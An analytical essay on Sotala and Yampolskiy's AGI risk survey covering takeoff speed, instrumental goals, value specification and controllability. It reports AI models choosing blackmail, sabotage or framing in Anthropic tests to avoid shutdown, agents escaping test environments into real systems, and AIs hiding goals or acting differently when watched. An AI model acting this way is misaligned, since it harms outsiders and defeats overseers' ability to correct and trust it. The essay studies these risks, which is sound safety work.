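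Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that diminishing returns need not prevent an explosion. The think tank considers a case in which AI does all the work of improving AI software with a fixed amount of hardware. Progress would speed up if each doubling of total research effort more than doubled the quality of the software, because the better software would supply more than enough extra effort for the next doubling. Forethought thinks the available evidence suggests that returns could be this high. But that evidence comes from a period when computing power was also growing fast, so it is hard to tell how much researchers would have achieved without the extra hardware.

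AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a million extra AGI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether more research labour could make up for a lack of computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, it could. In another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, extra labour was of little use without more computing power, and vice versa. The first result would allow an intelligence explosion from software alone, while the second would make it depend on the supply of chips. Data on four companies over ten years is too limited to show which result is right.

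### Without superintelligence

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, argues that the combined intelligence of a society will always outperform a single computer. He expects superintelligence to come from a "global brain" that joins everyone on Earth. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that AGIs could be spread across the world too. Copies of one AGI that communicated perfectly might be more like parts of a single mind than like separate people, and might come to make up most of the global brain. Superintelligence could then emerge from the global brain, as Heylighen expects, but he could still be wrong that it would be safe.

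McDermott's point that no known algorithm improves without limit is an objection only to the intelligence explosion. Copying needs no such algorithm, and AGIs of the same design might also coordinate better than people can. Speed would help in any contest with a deadline, including, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy, contests of social skill such as persuading people. A fast AGI could also use its extra time to study and practise. Deutsch partly answers this by arguing that people's ability to cope with change will grow along with the speed of technology. But this would help only if the new tools sped up people's decisions as well as the AGIs' actions.

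Another objection is that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to be of much use. Sotala's *How Feasible is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) examines this objection using research on human expertise, and focuses on experts' ability to simulate events mentally and recognise patterns. Sotala found that prediction has real limits but that AI could still do substantially better than humans. This is a more modest claim than an intelligence explosion, and it is plausible because human experts already do far better than beginners in the same unpredictable world.

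### The last human tasks

A takeoff might look slow until shortly before it became fast. Sotala and Yampolskiy imagine people and AGIs developing better AGIs together. Machines speed up the work they take over, but the work that still needs people limits the overall pace. Halving the human part could at most double the speed of development, but they write that cutting it from 50 per cent to 1 per cent could make development "ninety-nine times faster".

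That figure is wrong, although the idea behind it is sound. Their calculation uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science for how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. If people must do a share h of the work and machines do the rest s times as fast as people would, development becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times as fast as with people alone. The table gives the results for several values.

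| Share of work that needs people | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Machines infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

With infinitely fast machines, cutting the human share of the work from 50 per cent to 1 per cent raises the speed of development from 2 to 100 times the all-human speed, a 50-fold increase. "Ninety-nine times faster" would be correct for a start from 100 per cent. With machines only ten times as fast as people, the same cut makes development about five times as fast. A sudden jump therefore requires machines that are both very fast and able to do almost everything. Progress can then look modest until they take over the last human tasks.

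Two AI companies have recently published figures that give some idea of how far this has gone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that some researchers' agents cost as much as $23,000 a day. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the longer, four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

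If the two-to-four-hour tasks made up all of research and the agents were infinitely fast, the rise from 23 to 46 per cent would have increased the maximum speed-up from 1.3 to about 1.9 times. Another equal rise would increase it to 3.2 times, and one more to 12.5. This is only an illustration, because research also includes longer projects, waiting for experiments and deciding what to study. But it shows why AI may not progress steadily even if automation does.

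Google DeepMind's figures fit the early part of this pattern. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...". About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If those changes took people as long as before and the other 12 per cent took no time, programming would be only about 14 per cent faster. The company's index of AI capability had risen steadily, and the company credited one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

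Yet on 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The newspaper describes recursive self-improvement as AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than an AGI that builds the next one by itself. Such help could also make releases more frequent without making each model a bigger advance. For now, the October report is better evidence because, unlike Kavukcuoglu's remark, it contains measurements.

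Faster progress alone would not show that AI was improving AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The research group notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning, or training by reward. So a training method that people invented can produce an acceleration that looks much like the start of a takeoff. The share of AI research that humans still do is a better warning sign, though it would give little notice if AI quickly took over their last tasks.

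### Why speed matters for safety

Several of the survey's responses, such as bringing AGIs into society through law and trade, work only if the takeoff is soft. A soft takeoff would also leave time for what the philosopher Thomas Powers calls incremental machine ethics, in which developers solve moral problems one at a time as they arise, without first needing a complete theory of human values. In a hard takeoff, developers would have to get the AGI's goals right at the start because there would be little time to correct errors, so Yudkowsky regards it as the worst case and thinks it prudent to plan for one.

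Choosing a response based on how a takeoff begins is also unsafe, because its speed may change. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a takeoff that stays soft for ten years, long enough for people to feel secure, and then turns hard after a breakthrough in hardware. By then AGIs would be at work throughout the economy and harder to contain than a single AGI in a laboratory. Competition among AGIs could also do damage during the soft decade if it favoured those that ignored human values. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore want a response that works at either speed, and they give priority to AGIs that are safe by design. These AGIs would still have to keep up with less scrupulous rivals.

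## Why powerful AGIs might do harm without malice

AGIs that gain power by either route cause a catastrophe only if they use it in ways that harm people. Many sceptics accept that machines could become powerful but reject the idea that they would use their power this way. Hanson, for example, expects law and trade to protect people whatever the machines want. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that an AGI could wipe people out without being hostile, if it simply did not care whether they survived. They quote Yudkowsky's line that people are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Similarly, people who clear a forest to build houses harm the animals that live there, usually without any ill will towards them.

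Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that powerful AGIs might do harm without malice because resources and survival are useful to them and because human values are hard to specify. Critics have attacked these two arguments separately.

### The 2010 flash crash

Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the crash of American share prices on 6 May 2010 to show that machines can already do harm that nobody intended. According to the US regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The fund had set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points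 below its opening level before an automatic five-second pause in futures trading gave prices a chance to recover.

The selling program followed its owner's instructions, which left out the price even though the owner cared about it. By the time anyone could react, the damage was under way. Sotala and Yampolskiy also mention automatic weapons that malfunctioned and killed people, but the selling program is the better example because it worked correctly.

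The trading program in the 2010 Flash Crash is a poor model of an AGI because it had no plans and could not have resisted the pause in trading. Human dishonesty may also have played a part, since US prosecutors later accused a London trader of contributing to the crash with orders he meant to cancel. The crash shows that a machine can do harm because of what its instructions leave out, but to do lasting harm, an AGI would also have to keep people from correcting it.

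### Goals that help with almost any other goal

Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argue that an AGI would have a reason to resist correction even if nobody gave it one. A machine whose only goal is to deliver parcels can't deliver them while it is switched off, so staying on helps it reach its goal. More money, more computers and better software would also help. Philosophers call such aims instrumental goals, because an agent pursues them for the sake of something else. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that many kinds of AGI would tend to copy themselves, break into other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. They would also try to improve themselves, which could start an intelligence explosion that their designers never planned.

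An AGI that only answers questions could also have instrumental goals. More computing power would help it answer accurately, so it might slant its advice towards getting more, and give some worse answers now so that it can give better ones later. Forbidding particular behaviour may not be enough. Omohundro points out that an AGI built to be reluctant to improve itself could build a copy without that reluctance.

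Omohundro and Bostrom also argue that other agents could exploit an AGI whose preferences were inconsistent. Suppose an AGI owns computer A, but prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay a dollar for each change it prefers. A trader who owns B and C can sell it B for A and a dollar, then C for B and a dollar, and then A for C and a dollar. The AGI now has A again and three dollars less, and the trader can repeat the cycle. An AGI that foresaw this would want to make its preferences consistent, and so would behave more like the rational agents in economics textbooks.

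This adds less to the case for danger than it may seem to, because consistency does not determine what an agent wants. An AGI could consistently want to be switched off every evening. It could also avoid the loss by remembering its earlier trades and refusing the next one. Human preferences often violate the same axioms, as Sotala and Yampolskiy note when discussing value learning, yet people are seldom ruined this way. The main argument for danger therefore has to be that resources and survival are useful.

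Anne Jenkins partly shares Whitby's view that AGIs would have no particular motive to act against people. She considers AGI a real concern, but thinks a machine would turn on humans only if someone programmed it to value itself above them. The parcel machine is a good counterexample, because it places no value on itself but still has a reason to stay switched on. Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that the right design might partly avoid such behaviour, but add that the parts of a complex system might interact to produce goals its designers did not intend.

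Other writers expect intelligence to make AGIs behave well. Mark Waser argues that sufficiently intelligent minds would become cooperative because cooperation benefits them. András Kornai, drawing on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, suggests that any rational agent is logically committed to respecting the freedom and well-being of others. Bostrom, by contrast, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer Waser that cooperation works best between equals, and that an even better strategy is to look cooperative and cheat when nobody can punish it. They cite experiments in which people who felt powerful had less compassion for others' suffering and saw weaker people as objects to manipulate. AGIs might not share this tendency, but the experiments show that intelligence doesn't necessarily prevent it. The experiments don't refute Kornai, whose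 claim is about logic, but his argument depends on Gewirth's proof, which few moral philosophers accept.

### How much the argument from instrumental goals proves

Two philosophers have recently tested the argument with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, to preserve its present desires and to choose options that gave it more choices later. He did not find a general tendency to pursue the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

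Suppose an agent ranks four possible outcomes at random. One path leads to only one outcome, while another lets the agent choose among the other three. The second path contains its favourite three times out of four, so the agent will usually prefer the path that leaves it more choices. Money and survival often keep options open, but not always, and an agent can keep its options open without harming anyone.

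Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) is somewhat more favourable. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little, because we cannot always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A general and a banker, for example, have different kinds of power, and which is greater depends on the task. The claim predicts more for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would serve almost any purpose.

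Tarsney's result makes the argument strongest for a hard takeoff, in which one AGI might take control of the world. The argument is weaker if AGI develops gradually, because an AGI would then have to live among rivals for years and might gain more by keeping its agreements with them. Neither philosopher's calculation can show how real AGIs would behave, because developers try to choose good goals rather than random ones. The danger therefore also depends on how badly developers might fail.

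### Values that nobody can write down

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that developers with the best intentions could still easily fail. They cite Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who found that every moral theory proposed so far would have unacceptable results if a superintelligent machine carried it out. For example, a machine that had to satisfy as many preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted only things that were easy to provide. The rule seems sensible because people normally apply it to preferences they cannot rewrite.

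The complexity of value thesis holds that human values are too intricate for any such rule. Sotala and Yampolskiy support it with experiments in psychology and neuroscience that suggest people value more than pleasure and often don't know what they value. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom give an example of how much a rule can leave undefined. An AGI might accept that it is no crime to painlessly kill someone who will die within a microsecond anyway, if this does some other good. Most people would find little to object to in that rule, but the AGI could then redefine a microsecond as a thousand years.

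Sotala and Yampolskiy consider whether an AGI might need only a small core of human values, since past cultures had very different values from modern ones and future generations will probably differ again. But they note that people disagree about what belongs in the core, for example about whether freedom matters more than well-being.

Yudkowsky replies that value is fragile, meaning that a future with most human values could still be unacceptable if one were missing. An AGI that valued happiness but not novelty might fill a solar system with minds that had only the same perfect experience over and over.

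Whether value is fragile depends on how values combine. Suppose people value ten things equally and an AGI's goal includes only nine. A powerful AGI would probably spend nothing on the tenth, because that would leave more for the others. If the ten values add up, people lose about a tenth of the possible value. If they multiply, one zero makes the total zero. Novelty seems to multiply, since most pleasures lose their value when nothing else ever happens. Other values may only add to the total. For example, few people would call a future without opera worthless, though it would be poorer.

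Yudkowsky's example also differs from the risk that Sotala and Yampolskiy set out to explain. They define a catastrophe by its death toll, and nobody has to die in a world of endless identical bliss. By "human values" they mean basic ones that nearly everyone shares, such as preserving humanity and not reprogramming people's brains by force. An AGI that reliably respected those might create a disappointing future without causing a catastrophe. Fragility is therefore a stronger claim than they need. They only have to show that even the basic values are hard to specify, which the microsecond example does better than the solar system one.

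### Learning values from examples

The microsecond example assumes that someone has to write the rule down. Modern language models instead learn from vast amounts of human writing and can usually identify what is wrong with redefining a microsecond. This weakens the complexity argument, because developers no longer have to define every concept themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and posts as evhub, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He said he would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a median human, but he is still very worried about future models.

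Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that a sufficiently intelligent AGI would eventually understand human values but might disagree with them, just as people disagree with one another's values. They also warned that an AGI rewarded for good behaviour might behave well in tests and very differently elsewhere, or might hide its real goals until its training was over. For systems that learn, the hard part is therefore making good behaviour carry over to new situations.

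In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic used fictional scenarios to test whether a model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases. They then trained versions of the model on different material.

| Training material | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
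|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasons for it | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Even thousands of examples of the right behaviour in very similar situations helped little when the examples lacked reasons. Training on cases like the tests also failed to improve the model's results on separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test scores would have been too confident. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected this failure. But the conversations in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas worked as well as 28 times as much text that resembled the tests, though they looked unlike the tests themselves. They also improved the model's results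 on a broader audit. Good behaviour can therefore carry over to new situations if the training is right, though Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that it always will. They experimented mainly on smaller models and say that their audits cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour in some untested situation.

The blackmail tests also bear on instrumental goals. Some models that chose blackmail explained that being shut down would prevent them from pursuing the goal they had been given, which is Omohundro's argument almost word for word. They may have worked this out themselves or imitated the many stories in which a threatened AI fights back. Kutasov and colleagues favour imitation, because they found more misbehaviour when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and less after they trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, training on such stories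 and on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. If imitation is the main cause, better training could remove much of the problem. An AGI that worked the argument out itself would be harder to change, because the argument would still be valid after training.

More recent accounts from the same company are less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes a model's unwanted aims easier to miss, so Lindsey wants researchers to inspect models' internal activity directly.

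### Motives in the 2026 break-ins

Sotala and Yampolskiy predicted that AGIs would break into other machines, and events in 2026 partly resemble that prediction. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems, and that the European Union may open investigations as early as December.

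The agents' motives matter more here than the break-ins. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its own models, all during cybersecurity exercises that were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found that the models were reckless, because they kept trying to complete their task even when this could do harm, and that their reasoning was biased, because they explained away evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to escape oversight, and one model stopped when it realised that its target was real.

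The incidents therefore give little support to the idea that AI systems already seek power or survival. The hacking is also less surprising because the models were doing an exercise that called for it. But the incidents do support the claim about indifference. The models treated outsiders' interests as much less important than finishing the task, and they entered other systems to finish it. In a later simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply outside a simulation.

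Motives are also hard to establish. Anthropic first said that its models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, because the models had written this in their reasoning. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on their own account. When researchers replayed one incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

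### Why a few safe AGIs are not enough

Sotala and Yampolskiy end their discussion of harm with what they call the "frequently forgotten point" that making some AGIs safe would not be enough. Any solution must also ensure that most other AGIs, or perhaps nearly all of them, are either safe or unable to do much damage.

Even if each AGI is very likely to be safe, a large group of them may include one that isn't. If each of 1,000 AGIs independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be only about 37 per cent. With 10,000, it would be about one in 22,000. Real AGIs would not be independent, because copies of one design share its faults. Copying a safe design would therefore help a great deal, but a flaw in a widely copied design could make thousands of AGIs fail together.

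How many unsafe AGIs the world could tolerate depends on whether the safe ones could stop them. A safe majority might be enough if defence is easier than attack, but even a very large majority would not be enough if one AGI could release a deadly virus before anyone noticed. This also limits what Anthropic's training results can achieve. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may work differently at other companies, and a company that never tries them gets no benefit.

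### Yampolskiy's later view

Yampolskiy no longer expects anyone to solve the problem. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that nobody has shown how people could control an AI more capable than themselves, and that those who think it possible must prove it. In a September 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he said he began his safety work convinced that safe AI was achievable, but changed his mind as he looked more closely at each part of the problem.

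Yampolskiy illustrates the difficulty with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits until it reaches a safe place. Under aligned control, the car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a service station. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order, and might stop at a gym because it thinks the passenger needs exercise. The car becomes safer as it relies more on its own judgement, but the passenger loses control. He concludes that people can have protection or respect for their decisions, but not both.

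He also argues that complete obedience is logically impossible, because an AI ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whatever it does. This is true but proves little, since nobody needs an AI that can obey every order. The car example is more serious, though people accept the same exchange with doctors and pilots, whom they can dismiss. Whether the exchange is acceptable with an AI depends on whether people could still dismiss it.

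Another argument for uncontrollability comes from Rice's theorem in computer science, which implies that no general test can tell, for every possible program, whether it will behave safely. In *Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2025), Gabriel Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but point out that developers don't have to test every possible program, because they could build an AI only from operations already proved safe and require it always to stop running eventually. This avoids the limit set by the theorem, but nobody has built a leading AI system that way, and a proof of safety would still need a precise definition of safe behaviour, which is hard to give because human values are complex.

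In 2015 Yampolskiy and Sotala shared the doubt about such proofs but still wanted people to attempt them, and placed their long-term hopes in value learning. Yampolskiy now draws the opposite conclusion from the same doubt and urges developers to build narrow tools instead of general superintelligence. That is close to giving up AGI, a proposal he and Sotala had dismissed as unworkable. His later argument gives people a stronger reason to try giving it up but doesn't make them more likely to succeed.
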